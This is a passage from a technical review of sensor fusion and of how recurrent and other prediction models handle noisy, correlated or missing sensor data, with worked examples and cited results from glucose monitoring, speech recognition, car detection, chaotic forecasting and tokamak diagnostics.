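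Sameni uses the matrix to separate two decisions. An engineer who has the power or money for only one of two groups of sensors must select one. If subtracting the second group's matrix from the first's leaves a positive definite matrix, the first group gives a smaller error for every quantity. Otherwise, the second group is at least as good for at least one quantity. For example, one positioning unit might have an error variance of 1 from east to west and 4 from north to south, and another might have the reverse. Neither is better overall, so the choice depends on which direction matters more.

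An engineer who can use both groups should fuse them, because the matrix for the combination is never smaller than the matrix for either group alone. If their errors are independent, the two positioning units together have an error variance of 0.8 in each direction.

The matrix also shows why noise level alone is a poor reason to discard a sensor. A weighbridge measures the total weight of a truck's cargo and fuel with an error variance of 1. Its matrix has no inverse because the cargo weight cannot be determined from the total alone. Adding a fuel gauge with an error variance of 9 makes this possible, since subtracting its reading from the total gives the cargo weight with an error variance of 10.

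### Errors that sensors share

Two monitors on the same arm may both go wrong when the wearer lies on it. If their errors have variances of 1 and 9 and correlation ρ, the best weight on the second reading is

w = (1 − 3ρ) / (10 − 6ρ)

and the resulting error variance is 9(1 − ρ²)/(10 − 6ρ). The table compares this with the weights 0.9 and 0.1, which are right only for independent errors, and with an equal average.

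| Correlation | Best weight on second monitor | Error variance with best weights | With 0.9 and 0.1 | Equal average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 2.50 |
| 1/3 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.08 | 3.00 |
| 0.6 | −0.125 | 0.90 | 1.22 | 3.40 |
| 0.9 | −0.37 | 0.37 | 1.39 | 3.85 |

At a correlation of 1/3, the second monitor adds nothing. This is the simplest case of what Sameni calls redundancy, which can affect only the sensor with the weaker signal-to-noise ratio.

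When the correlation is above 1/3, the best weight for the second reading is negative. The shared error is larger in that reading, so the program can use it to estimate the error and subtract it. At a correlation of 1, the second monitor's error is always exactly three times the first's. If glucose is 100 and the monitors read 102 and 106, then 1.5 × 102 − 0.5 × 106 gives 100.

This works only if the engineer knows the correlation. Weights chosen for a correlation of 0.9 give an error variance of 3.1 if the errors are independent, three times that of the first monitor alone. Inverse-variance weights are safer, but they still do worse than the first monitor alone once the correlation exceeds about 0.19.

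Shared errors also limit how much averaging many identical sensors reduces the error, much as correlated noise limits averaging over time. If each sensor's error has a variance of 1 and the errors of every pair have correlation ρ, the average of n readings has an error variance of ρ + (1 − ρ)/n. With ρ = 0.3, ten sensors give a variance of 0.37, and adding more can't bring it below 0.3.

### The cost of estimating the weights

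An engineer who doesn't know the variances can estimate them from repeated readings and use the estimates in the inverse-variance formula. The resulting weighted mean is called the Graybill-Deal estimator. *Performance of the Graybill-Deal Estimator via Pitman Closeness Criterion* reports the known result that, for two sources, this mean is reliably more accurate than either source's own mean only if there are at least 11 readings from each source, or 10 from one and at least 19 from the other. With fewer readings, the estimated weights can be so far off that the better source alone would be more accurate.

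The cost rises with the number of sensors. Least squares, the standard way to fit a linear model, learns one weight for each of d inputs from n examples. For inputs with a Gaussian distribution and zero mean, its expected squared error on a new example is

σ² × [1 + d / (n − d − 1)]

provided n is greater than d + 1. Here σ² is the error variance that would remain with perfect weights, and the fraction is the cost of having to estimate them. *Double Descent for Random Fourier Series Models* (2026) credits Breiman and Freedman with deriving the risk for this Gaussian model.

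Suppose five good sensors leave σ² = 1. Fifteen weaker ones would lower it to 0.8, so they carry real information about the target. Whether they help depends on how many examples are available:

| Training examples | Error with 5 sensors | Error with 20 sensors |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1.21 | 2.58 |
| 81 | 1.07 | 1.07 |
| 300 | 1.02 | 0.86 |

With 30 examples, the extra sensors more than double the error. Memory has the same drawback in a linear model, because each past reading in the window needs its own weight. A window of 20 readings from each of five sensors has 100 inputs.

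The formula's value becomes very large as d approaches n, but the formula does not cover models with more inputs than examples. *Two models of double descent for weak features* (2019) analysed such models when least squares picks the smallest weights that fit the data. The error peaks when the number of inputs is close to the number of examples, then falls again as more inputs are added. This result applies when there are many inputs, each too weak to select individually. A model with far more inputs than examples may therefore avoid the peak, but a model with 20 sensors and 30 examples is close to it.

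### Catastrophic fusion

Weights that were right when the engineer set them can become wrong if a sensor degrades. With a fixed weight w on the second monitor, the combination has a lower error than the first monitor alone only while s is below 2/w − 1. This limit is 3 for an equal average, as before, and 19 for a weight of 0.1, so with a small weight the second monitor can get much noisier before including it increases the error.

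Fixed weights give no protection if the better monitor degrades. Suppose the weights are 0.9 and 0.1 and the first monitor's error variance rises from 1 to 25. The combination has an error variance of 20.3, although the second monitor alone would give 9 and updating the weights would give 6.6. This is a practical worry for wearable devices. *BioSync* (2026) notes that their noise differs between people and recording sessions, for instance because electrodes move or an optical sensor sits loosely.

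Movellan and Mineiro (1998), in *Robust Sensor Fusion*, used the term catastrophic fusion for cases where a system that combines several sources does worse than one of its components would alone. They studied speech recognition from sound and video of the speaker's lips. The standard method scores each candidate word separately on the two channels, then adds the scores. In *Bayesian Robustification for Audio Visual Fusion*, they noted that this method minimises errors only if the model of each channel is correct, and that in practice a channel outside its normal conditions often gains influence.

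For example, suppose the video channel produces a single number x, which should be near 0 for one word and near 1 for another, with a noise variance of 1. The score depends on squared distance, so the evidence for the second word is x² − (x − 1)², or 2x − 1. A reading of 100 is far from both values, but it still gives the second word a very large advantage.

Movellan and Mineiro's remedy was to estimate the noise level from the reading itself, separately for each candidate word. This replaces the squared distances with their logarithms:

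| Video reading x | Evidence with fixed noise level | Evidence with estimated noise level |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1.39 |
| 10 | 19 | 0.21 |
| 100 | 199 | 0.02 |

With the estimated noise level, a reading far from both words implies that the channel is noisy, and its influence fades.

The researchers tested both methods on 96 recordings of twelve students saying the digits one to four. The models learned from clean recordings of eleven students and then had to recognise the digits spoken by the twelfth, with car noise added to the sound or a grey patch covering part of the image. Clean sound alone gave 95.8% accuracy. Adding a completely covered video, which can do no better than chance, reduced accuracy to 61.5% with the standard method. With the remedy, accuracy was 93.8%, which was not significantly different from sound alone. The standard method failed even though the researchers had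 multiplied the video score by 0.18, the best value in their earlier tuning, because a small fixed weight does not stop the evidence from growing without limit.

On clean data, the remedy got only one more recording wrong than the standard method. Movellan and Mineiro concluded that it does not exhibit catastrophic fusion, but it did in one of their own tests. With a fifth of the image covered, the remedy scored 62.5% using video alone. Adding sound that was almost entirely masked by noise lowered the score to 41.7%. Estimating the noise from the same reading that the system is trying to interpret therefore reduces the problem but does not fully solve it.

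*On Robustness to Missing Video for Audiovisual Speech Recognition* (2023) still uses their standard for success, requiring that missing video frames never make a model worse than one that uses sound alone. Newer methods try to learn how reliable each source is. *General Incomplete Multimodal Learning via Dynamic Quality Perception* (2026) adds known amounts of noise during training and teaches a small network to predict the amount. That prediction then guides how much weight each source gets. The paper argues that indirect measures, such as statistics of the model's own predictions, become misleading when the noise is very weak or very severe.

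### Hidden reliance on one source

Two sources often contain some of the same information. For example, a camera and a lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, can both show that there is a car ahead. *On Single Source Robustness in Deep Fusion Models* (Kim and Ghosh, 2019) shows that, despite this overlap, a model that uses both sources is not guaranteed to cope when either fails, even if the model is linear.

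They assumed that the target is a sum of three parts:

y = β₁z₁ + β₂z₂ + β₃z₃

Only source 1 contains z₁, only source 2 contains z₂, and both contain z₃. The model can take z₃ from either source, with weights g₁ and g₂. It predicts y perfectly on clean data with any split where g₁ + g₂ = β₃, so we can't use accuracy on clean data to predict how the model will behave when one source fails.

To see the difference, let the three coefficients be 3, 1 and 4, and let noise of variance 1 affect every component of a corrupted source. The expected squared errors are:

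| Split of shared part (g₁, g₂) | Clean data | Noise in source 1 | Noise in source 2 | Noise in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 0 | 0 | 25 | 1 | 26 |
| 2, 2 | 0 | 13 | 5 | 18 |
| 1, 3 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 20 |

The first model breaks down if source 1 becomes noisy. Adding noise to both sources during training, a common way to make models robust, leads to the even split, which has the lowest error in the last column. But when only one source is noisy, the even split's error can reach 13, compared with at most 10 for the split of 1 and 3. Source 1 already matters more because of z₁, so the model should take most of the shared part from source 2.

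Kim and Ghosh therefore proposed training models to minimize the largest loss that noise in any single source causes. They also point out that feature selection usually removes duplicate information, even though duplicates can protect a model when a source fails. A model trained on clean data can still split weight evenly across duplicates, as the usual least-squares solution does by picking the smallest weights.

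For deep networks, nobody knows in advance which features are shared, so Kim and Ghosh alternate between clean and corrupted batches of training data. For each corrupted batch, they run the network once per source, adding noise to that source alone, and train on the run with the largest loss. Another version needs less computation because it corrupts the sources in turn without comparing their losses.

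They tried both on AVOD, a network that detects cars from camera images and lidar by averaging the two sets of features. The table gives average precision, a standard detection score, for locating cars in three dimensions at the middle of three difficulty levels. The last column gives the score with random noise added to one source, whichever lowers the score more.

| Training | Clean data (%) | One noisy source (%) |
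|---|---|---|
| Clean data only | 72.7 | 41.8 |
| Noise in both sources at once | 66.7 | 52.7 |
| Noise in one source, largest loss | 67.1 | 62.1 |
| Noise in one source, in turn | 67.6 | 57.6 |

Training on the largest loss recovered about two thirds of the accuracy lost to the noise. It also lowered accuracy on clean data by more than five points at this difficulty, though by almost nothing on easy cars. Training and testing used the same kind of noise, so these scores may be optimistic.

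Kim and Ghosh also replaced the averaging step with a layer that learns which features from the two sources to mix. When trained only on clean data, this layer raised the score with one noisy source from 41.8% to 54.0%, but lowered the score on clean data from 72.7% to 67.7%. The advantage of their training method, which trains on the largest loss, was less consistent with the new layer. With one noisy source, the method still did better at the middle difficulty, but on easy cars it scored 68.2%, against 74.2% for training with noise in both sources.

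The same kind of training can also cover missing sensors. *Robust Multimodal mmWave Beam Prediction under Sensor Degradation* (2026) trains a network to choose the direction of a radio beam from several sensors, using a mix of clean, partly degraded and entirely missing readings. The network receives zeros in place of the missing readings, without trying to reconstruct them, and learns to rely on the sensors that still work.

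## What recurrent networks learn from noisy simulated signals

When a real sensor gives a wrong reading, there is often no record of the right one. Researchers therefore generate signals from known equations and add noise of a known size. They can then score a model against the true signal instead of other noisy readings, and train the same network several times, changing only the noise.

### Training noise in the simplest model

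Suppose a memoryless model estimates how far glucose is from its usual level. Choose units in which the true deviation has mean zero and variance 1. The sensor adds independent noise of variance r, and the model multiplies each reading by a weight w. Its expected squared error is

(1 − w)² + w²r

The first term is the error from shrinking the true deviation, and the second is the noise that gets through. The sum is smallest at w = 1/(1 + r), so training on clean readings gives a weight of 1, and training with r = 1 gives 0.5. The table shows how each model does on clean and noisy readings.

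| Training data | Error on clean readings | Error on noisy readings |
|---|---|---|
| Clean (w = 1) | 0 | 1 |
| Noisy (w = 0.5) | 0.25 | 0.5 |

A model that always outputs zero would have an error of 1. The model trained on clean data does no better when the sensor is noisy. Training with noise halves the error, but the model then outputs 1 for a true deviation of 2, even when the sensor is perfect.

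The weight here equals the gain of a filter whose forecast is always zero. If memory provided a better forecast, the best weight would be even lower.

### An LSTM on the Mackey-Glass series

Yeo (2019), in *Short note on the behavior of recurrent neural network*, examined how an LSTM adjusts to noise in its training data. The signal came from the Mackey-Glass equation, which its inventors published in 1977 in a paper on physiological control systems:

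dμ/dt = 0.2μ(t − 17) / (1 + μ(t − 17)¹⁰) − 0.1μ(t)

The signal's rate of change depends on its value 17 time units earlier, so a network needs memory to predict it even with a perfect sensor. The signal is also chaotic, so nearly identical histories soon lead to very different futures.

Yeo took one reading per time unit and added white noise with a standard deviation of 0, 0.02, 0.04, 0.08, 0.16, 0.32 or 0.64 times the signal's. For each noise level, Yeo trained a separate LSTM with 128 memory cells to predict the next reading. The networks trained on noisy data never saw the true signal, but they could still learn it. The noise in the next reading is unrelated to anything in the past, so the best prediction of that reading is the true value.

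Yeo measured how much the current reading and the previous hidden state each contributed to the gates and the new content. As the training noise grew, the hidden state's contribution became much larger than the reading's.

The table gives some of the prediction errors, measured against the true signal and divided by its standard deviation. The last column gives the errors of a rule that repeats the current reading.

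| Noise in training | Noise in use | LSTM's error | Error from repeating the reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.268 | 0.147 |
| 0.02 | 0.64 | 0.332 | 0.658 |
| 0.64 | 0.02 | about 0.05 | 0.147 |
| 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.141 | 0.658 |

The network trained on clean data turned noise of 0.02 into an error 13 times as large, possibly because memory can also amplify noise. On a smooth signal, extending the line through the last two readings, 2yₜ − yₜ₋₁, predicts the next value well. This rule more than doubles the standard deviation of white noise. A rule that also accounts for curvature, 3yₜ − 3yₜ₋₁ + yₜ₋₂, multiplies it by more than four. Training on clean data does not penalise such rules, so a network may learn to subtract past readings from one another instead of averaging them.

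Even a little training noise made a large difference. The network trained at 0.02 had half the error of the repeating rule when the noise was 32 times stronger than in training. The network trained at 0.64 removed almost four fifths of the noise at that level, but its error stayed at about 0.05 on perfect readings. Like the regression with a weight of 0.5, it could not take full advantage of a better sensor. *Model-free prediction of noisy chaotic time series by deep learning* (Yeo, 2017) had reported similar results with noise of 0.3. The LSTM's error was about 22% of the noise on the Mackey-Glass series and 30% on the Ikeda equation, another chaotic system with a delay.

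In the 2019 study, Yeo also tested the networks on clean readings in which one reading every 150 steps was too high by 1, a large jump for a signal that stays roughly between 0 and 1.5. The output of the network trained on clean data moved by about 1.7 times the jump. With a training noise level of 0.02, the output moved by 0.36 times the jump and recovered after about 20 steps. With a level of 0.64, it moved still less but took 25 to 30 steps to recover. Across the seven networks, recovery time increased with training noise.

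A filter with a lower gain shows the same pattern, but a random-walk filter cannot move by 1.7 times the jump, because its gain is at most 1. The LSTM also predicts better than such a filter would. For a random walk with the same typical step as the Mackey-Glass series, the best gain would be 0.98 at a noise level of 0.02 and 0.20 at 0.64. At the higher level, the filter would predict the next value with an error of about 0.32, compared with 0.141 for the LSTM. The LSTM has learned how the signal moves, so it can rely less on each reading without lagging as far behind.

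A network can produce estimates like a filter's without representing uncertainty as a filter does. Kalburge and Lengyel (2025), in *When sufficiency is insufficient*, trained GRUs with 13 hidden units on a simulated signal whose noise variance changed from one sequence to the next. The networks had to infer the noise level from the readings. The best long-run gain ranged from about 0.71 for the cleanest sequences to 0.38 for the noisiest. The networks' estimates were accurate.

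Kalburge and Lengyel then trained other networks to recover the ideal filter's probabilities for the true value, and the individual past readings, from the hidden state. They recovered the probabilities less accurately from the hidden state than from a plain list of the last 13 readings. The hidden state also retained more detail about past readings than the ideal filter needs. An engineer therefore can't assume that an accurate recurrent network contains a usable measure of its own uncertainty.

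### Forecasting chaotic signals

Noise matters more when a model predicts many steps ahead. *Machine-Precision Prediction of Low-Dimensional Chaotic Systems from Noise-Free Data* (2025) reports that a learning method can predict simple chaotic systems to the limits of 64-bit arithmetic if its data contain no noise. With noisy readings, the error in the starting point grows exponentially. Researchers measure this growth in Lyapunov times. One Lyapunov time is how long a small error takes to grow by a factor of about 2.7.

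In *Sensitivity of Chaotic Dynamics Prediction to Observation Noise*, Sangiorgio, Dercole and Guariso (2021) tested neural networks on four simulated chaotic systems, retraining them at each noise level. The table shows how many Lyapunov times ahead each method could predict the Hénon map, a simple two-dimensional system, before the forecast's R² score fell to 0.5. A perfect forecast scores 1, and always predicting the average scores 0.

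| Method | No noise | 0.5% noise | 1% noise | 5% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memoryless-layer network, one step at a time | 6.43 | 3.86 | 3.43 | 2.14 |
| Memoryless-layer network, all steps at once | 3.00 | 3.00 | 2.57 | 2.14 |
| LSTM, usual training | over 7.28 | 3.86 | 3.43 | 2.14 |
| LSTM, trained on its own predictions | over 7.28 | 4.29 | 3.86 | 2.57 |
| True equations | no limit | 3.86 | 3.43 | 2.16 |

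The networks in the first two rows have no hidden state but receive a short window of readings. Teacher forcing, the usual way to train an LSTM, gives the network the recorded value at each step of the forecast. In use, the network has only its own predictions as input. Feeding it those predictions during training removes the mismatch.

This LSTM predicted further ahead than the true equations did. A forecast from the equations starts from noisy readings and follows a single path, which eventually bears no relation to the real one. It then scores about −1, which is worse than predicting the average. A network trained on the whole forecast can instead move towards the average as the future becomes less certain.

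Sangiorgio and colleagues concluded that knowing the true equations is practically useless for accuracy if a suitable network is available. That conclusion is too strong, because they started the equations directly from the last few noisy readings. A filter could use the same equations to estimate a better starting point from many more readings.

Noise can also change which of two models is more accurate. *Adaptive Nonlinear Vector Autoregression* (Azimov, López-Moreno and colleagues, 2025) compared two models that use windows of past readings. The first is a linear model whose inputs are the readings and the products of pairs of readings. The second learns its own nonlinear features. On clean data from the Lorenz-63 system, whose equations contain such products, the first model's error after 100 steps was 0.010, compared with 0.061 for the second. With 10%, 20% or 30% noise, the second model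 had the lower average error. Multiplying two noisy readings also multiplies their errors, and the first model cannot change its features to avoid this.

Azimov and colleagues left LSTMs out of the comparison because an earlier study had ranked them lower on noise-free data, but their own results show why that reason is weak.

How closely the training noise has to match the noise in use depends on how large the noise in use is. *Tailored Forecasting from Short Time Series via Meta-learning* (2025) found that training noise made little difference when the noise in use was below about 1% of the signal's standard deviation. When it was above about 10%, the forecasts remained robust if the training data had similar noise.

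A network that relies on its own dynamics still needs new readings eventually. In *A Score Filter Enhanced Data Assimilation Framework for Data-Driven Dynamical Systems*, Tang, Bausback and colleagues (2026) trained an LSTM on a chaotic system with 20 variables. The LSTM predicted well one step ahead when given the true past values, but drifted away from the true system when it ran on its own predictions.

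They then used a filter to correct the predictions with noisy observations, available for 15 of every 20 steps. This kept the estimates close to the truth. It also worked for an LSTM trained on noisy data and for one with too little training, although their errors rose sharply during the five steps without observations.

### A wrong item in a sequence

Cui, Ahmad and Hawkins (2015), in *Continuous online sequence learning with an unsupervised neural network model*, tested memory for exact items. To predict the last symbol in sequences such as A-B-C-D and X-B-C-Y, a model has to remember the first. The researchers used longer sequences of this kind and disrupted them by replacing the second, third or fourth symbol with a random one.

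One study compared an LSTM with the researchers' own brain-inspired model. When the disruption was present throughout training, neither model predicted perfectly, but the LSTM did slightly better. The brain-inspired model was right about half the time, which a model can achieve from the latest symbol alone.

When the disruption began only after both models had learned the clean sequences perfectly, their model again fell to about 50%, and the LSTM fell below that. The LSTM would have done better by relying only on the latest symbol.

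### Learning a rule from flipped bits

In the regression, noise made the best weight smaller than the true one. Noise can also change which rule a network should learn. Suppose the true answer is 1 only when two random bits are both 1, and noise flips each bit with probability 0.3. If both noisy bits are 1, the chance that both true bits are 1 is 0.7², or 49%, so the best guess is always 0. A network that learns this has the lowest possible error on noisy data, but it is wrong on a quarter of clean inputs.

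In *Trapped by Simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained LSTMs and Transformers to read strings of random bits, some of them flipped, and predict an answer computed from the original string. The answer depended on only a few of the bits, and the networks had to learn which. The researchers then tested whether the networks gave the right answers for strings with no flipped bits.

Each type of network was trained 300 times on 2,000 examples to find the majority value of five chosen bits among 20 or 40. Even with modest noise, the median Transformer beat the best LSTM. Transformers also more often learned parity, which is whether the number of ones among the chosen bits is odd. For both tasks, unusually, the best rule for noisy data is also the true rule. With a majority of four bits, a tie counts as 1, so the answers are no longer balanced and the best rule for noisy data can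 differ from the true one. In that case, the Transformers' advantage almost disappeared.

For random rules, the Transformers were nearly optimal on noisy strings but generally failed on clean ones. Transformers tend to learn simple rules, ones where changing one bit seldom changes the answer, and the best rule for noisy strings is usually simpler than the true one. In a controlled test with one such rule, LSTMs failed because they instead memorised the training examples, learning neither the true rule nor the simpler one.

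Adding a reward for more complex rules let the Transformers find the true rule in that test, but only in a narrow range of settings. All these experiments used independent flips, and Peters and colleagues note that the effects often require more noise than natural data may contain.

### Different kinds of noise

Most of these experiments used white noise or independent flips. Janssen, Schaller and Rosenhahn (2025), in *Benchmarking M-LTSF*, tested forecasting models with five kinds:

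- white noise
- Brownian noise, the running sum of white noise
- brief spikes
- noise that grows with the signal's trend
- noise that grows and shrinks with its repeating cycle.

The models were trained on noisy data and scored against the clean signal. Each model received 96 readings from each of 800 channels and predicted the next 96.

When the noise was as strong as the signal, Brownian noise did the most damage to all four models. It drifts, so a model can easily mistake it for a real change. The ranking of the other kinds of noise depended on the model. S-Mamba, a state-space model, was more sensitive to trend noise than to cyclical noise, while the reverse was true of iTransformer, a Transformer. R-Linear, a linear model, had a fairly high error even with little noise, so cleaner data hardly helped it.

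A model that ranks first under one kind of noise may lose its lead under another. However, in these comparisons Janssen and colleagues tested each model on the waveform it predicted best, so the results show each model's weak points more clearly than which model is better on the same data. With weak noise, S-Mamba was the most accurate overall.

Even without noise, all four models did much worse when some of the signal's cycles lasted longer than the 96-reading window. The average squared error was about 0.575 higher than in the best frequency range, an increase of more than half the signal's variance. The window was too short to contain a full cycle, so the models treated part of a cycle as a trend.

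### What simulated signals leave out

In the experiments on noisy continuous signals, the equations that generated the signal stayed the same from training to use, which favours a network that relies on its own dynamics. If illness changes how someone's glucose behaves, a network that has learned to give new readings little weight may keep predicting the old pattern. The Mackey-Glass study measured how long one bad reading affects the network, but not how long the network takes to respond to a real change.

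Simulated noise also leaves out whatever the researcher did not think to include. Training with white noise does not expose a network to a sensor that sticks at one value for an hour, or to two sensors that fail together. Janssen and colleagues call for tests on real data whose noise is well understood.

Sangiorgio and colleagues also tested their networks on real measurements of sunlight in Como, Italy, and the networks ranked differently. The LSTM trained in the usual way, which had matched the true equations on the noisy Hénon map, did far worse than the other networks. The network that predicted all steps at once, which had been among the weakest on the simulated systems, came close to the best LSTM.

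About 57% of the sunlight readings were zero, mostly because they were taken at night, and these easy predictions raised every network's score. The researchers also scored the daytime forecasts separately for this reason. They still had to compare the forecasts with recorded sunlight, so sensor errors could count as forecast errors.

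## Prediction models tested on corrupted sensor data

An artificial pancreas doses insulin automatically. A glucose monitor sends readings to a control program, which calculates the dose and sends a command to an insulin pump. Some designs add a safety monitor, a second program that checks each command before the pump carries it out. The safety monitor has to predict whether the command will lead to dangerously high or low glucose in the hours ahead.

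Prediction models used for practical tasks can rely more or less on past readings, as can networks trained on simulated signals, but their errors have more serious consequences. Researchers usually train these models on clean data and corrupt only the test data. The results therefore show how well a model handles noise that was absent from its training data, not how well it could use memory if it were trained on noisy readings.

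### Safety monitors for an artificial pancreas

*Robustness Testing of Data and Knowledge Driven Anomaly Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Zhou, Kouzel and Alemzadeh, 2022) compared two safety monitors: an LSTM and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), an ordinary network without a hidden state. The researchers used two simulators of people with type 1 diabetes, Glucosym and UVA-Padova, with faults in the control programs that led to unsafe commands. They then added Gaussian noise to the sensor data, with a standard deviation of 0.1 to 1 times that of the data.

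They scored the monitors by F1 = 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision, the share of alarms that were correct, and R is recall, the share of hazards that the monitor detected.

| | Glucosym | UVA-Padova |
|---|---|---|
| MLP, clean F1 | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| LSTM, clean F1 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| MLP with noise | Fell by 9.1% | Rose as the noise increased |
| LSTM with noise | Fell by 36.8% | Fell by less than on Glucosym |

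If the percentages are relative to the clean scores, noise on Glucosym lowered the LSTM's score from 0.93 to about 0.59 and the MLP's from 0.89 to about 0.81. The LSTM went from slightly better than the MLP to much worse, so its higher clean score does not fully explain its larger relative drop.

This is evidence about memory only if the MLP saw less of the past than the LSTM did. The 2022 paper leaves that unclear, because its general formula lets any monitor use a summary of recent readings, such as an average. *Data-driven Design of Context-aware Monitors for Hazard Prediction in Artificial Pancreas Systems* (Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues, 2021), an earlier paper from the same group, describes the same two designs more fully. Its MLP received only the current state and the current insulin command, while its LSTM received six time steps, or 30 minutes of data.

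The MLP may still have received a little information about the past. The safety rules in the 2021 paper use the rate at which glucose is changing and the amount of insulin still active in the body, which depend on earlier glucose levels and insulin doses. The "current state" given to the MLP may have included these two quantities.

The researchers suggest that the LSTM is more sensitive because noise disturbs its short-term memory as well as its current input. But using a larger number of noisy readings doesn't necessarily make the output noisier. If a network averages six readings with independent errors, the noise variance is a sixth of that of one reading. If it subtracts the first of those readings from the last to estimate the glucose trend, the variance is twice that of one reading, or twelve times that of the average.

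Like Yeo's LSTM trained on clean data, this LSTM may have learned to subtract. The drop on Glucosym may therefore be due to how it learned to use its memory rather than to having memory at all.

A general weakness of memory would also have shown up on UVA-Padova. The researchers attribute the LSTM's smaller drop there to a different distribution of sensor data and a higher percentage of faulty samples, 39.3% compared with 33.9%. In the 2021 paper, however, those figures are the percentages of simulations in which a hazard occurred.

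Even if these percentages were shares of samples, they would explain little. A monitor that catches 90% of hazards and raises a false alarm on 10% of safe samples would have an F1 of 0.86 if 33.9% of the samples were hazardous and 0.88 if 39.3% were. The difference in the data could matter more, but the researchers did not vary it separately.

The MLP's score on UVA-Padova rises because noise makes it raise more alarms, some of which happen to be right, so the rise is not a sign of robustness either. Zhou and colleagues found in 2021 that this type of monitor missed 45% of hazardous samples there even without added noise, leaving many for extra alarms to catch. For example, if recall rises from 0.55 to 0.80 while precision falls from 0.86 to 0.70, F1 rises from 0.67 to 0.75. The 2022 paper gives the same explanation and reports that precision did fall.

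Extra alarms can do harm. When the monitors in the 2021 study corrected insulin commands automatically, the MLP prevented 39% of the hazards, but its false alarms caused 177 new ones. A monitor based on safety rules, with thresholds fitted to the data, prevented 54% and caused only 8.

Zhou and colleagues also tested deliberate attacks, which are small changes to the inputs chosen to increase the model's error. On UVA-Padova, where the LSTM had coped fairly well with random noise, attacks lowered its F1 more than they lowered the MLP's. This is consistent with how errors average out. Random errors of typical size e in six readings shift their average by about 0.4e, but an attacker can push all six readings in the same direction and shift it by the full e.

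Finally, the researchers retrained both networks with a penalty for contradicting safety rules. Under one rule, any command other than stopping insulin is unsafe when glucose is below 70 mg/dL. With clean inputs, the penalty lowered the LSTM's F1 from 0.93 to 0.86 on Glucosym and from 0.95 to 0.90 on UVA-Padova. But under attack, the retrained LSTM had the highest F1 of all the monitors on both simulators. An LSTM's sensitivity to bad inputs thus depends heavily on how it was trained.

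### Window length in weather forecasts

A more direct way to study memory is to keep the same type of network and change only the window length. In *Evaluating the Sensitivity of BiLSTM Forecasting Models to Sequence Length*, Albelali and Ahmed (2025) did this with a bidirectional LSTM, which reads the window both forwards and backwards. The model forecast temperature from past temperatures in one small daily dataset (1,426 records) and two large hourly ones (95,936 and 35,044 records).

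The researchers scaled the temperatures to between 0 and 1 and trained the network with windows of 10 and 30 readings. They repeated this after adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. The table gives the root mean squared errors.

| Condition | Daily | Hourly, larger set | Hourly, smaller set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, 10 readings | 0.049 | 0.0181 | 0.0188 |
| Clean, 30 readings | 0.059 | 0.0173 | 0.0185 |
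| Noisy, 10 readings | 0.094 | 0.085 | 0.087 |
| Noisy, 30 readings | 0.105 | 0.079 | 0.082 |

In the paper's results, the combination of long windows and noise gave the highest errors only on the daily data. On both hourly datasets, the longer window reduced the error under noise, by 7% on the larger one and 6% on the smaller. This contradicts the paper's discussion, which reports that the combination gave the highest errors on all three datasets. According to the abstract, the combination also caused the largest decline in stability.

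Filtering theory predicts that the best memory length increases with noise, and the hourly results fit this. The longer window reduced the error more on noisy data than on clean data, where the reductions were only 4% and 2%. That window also covers a whole day, so the network's input includes the temperature at the same hour the day before. This could help on clean data too, but it may help more when the latest readings are unreliable.

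On the daily data, the longer window raised the error by 19% without noise and by 12% with it, so noise did not make the longer window more harmful in relative terms. The network had only about 1,000 days to train on, and its three layers contain more than 300,000 weights if each direction has the listed number of units, so overfitting is a plausible cause of the increase, as Albelali and Ahmed argue.

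How the researchers added the noise affects what the errors mean. They added it to the target variable, the temperature the network has to forecast. When the network forecasts from past temperatures alone, this variable is also its input. Readers can use the published scores to check whether the test targets were noisy too.

The paper reports both R² and root mean squared error. Since R² = 1 − (squared error)/(variance of the target), these two scores determine the variance of the test targets. On the larger hourly dataset, this variance rises from about 0.0239 without noise to 0.0286 with noise. It rises by almost the same amount on the other two datasets, which corresponds to added noise with a standard deviation of about 0.07.

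A perfect forecast of the true temperature would therefore still have an error of about 0.07. On the larger hourly dataset, this noise accounts for roughly two thirds of the squared error with the short window. Subtracting it leaves an error of about 0.05 on each hourly dataset with 10 readings and about 0.04 with 30, so the longer window reduced the avoidable error by more than the table shows.

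These estimates are rough. The paper reports one score per condition and doesn't show how much scores vary between training runs, so the differences of 2% and 4% on clean hourly data could easily be due to chance. The paper also gives the longer window as 30 readings in its methods but as 40 in one part of its results.

### Gaps at the start and end of the window

A fault can also remove readings entirely. A tokamak is a machine that uses magnetic fields to confine hot plasma for nuclear fusion. In a disruption, the plasma loses confinement within milliseconds and releases its energy into the walls. The heat and electromagnetic pulses around a disruption can also damage sensors, so a model may lose its latest readings when they matter most for its predictions.

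*Benchmarking Sensor Robustness in Plasma Diagnostic Models* (Gupta, July 2026) tested four models on data from MAST, a British tokamak that ran until 2013. All four used memory of past readings, taking 150 milliseconds of data from 18 channels to predict the plasma current 100 milliseconds later. An LSTM, a Transformer and a convolutional network (CNN), which applies learned filters to short stretches of a signal, received the data as 600 time steps. XGBoost, a collection of decision trees, received 142 summary statistics, such as each signal's average, slope and last value.

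Gupta trained the models on 200 plasma runs without adding faults, then replaced readings with zeros in 50 test runs. There were six types of failure:

- scattered single values
- randomly chosen channels
- one category of sensor at a time
- groups of related sensors
- a gap at the start, at the end or at a random place in the window
- a gap at the very end, just before the moment to predict.

The last two types overlap because both include gaps at the end. The table shows how much the error rose when single values or stretches of time were missing, while removing whole sensors raises different questions.

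| Missing readings | XGBoost | LSTM | Transformer | CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of all values, at random | 145% | 57% | 85% | 201% |
| First 60% of the window | −1% | 0% | 53% | up to 29% |
| Last 20% to 60% of the window | 8% to 37% | 212% throughout | 143% to 205% | 68% to 168% |

On clean data, the errors were all close to half the standard deviation of the plasma current. With the end of the window missing, the LSTM's error was 1.55 standard deviations, while always predicting the average would have given an error of 1 standard deviation.

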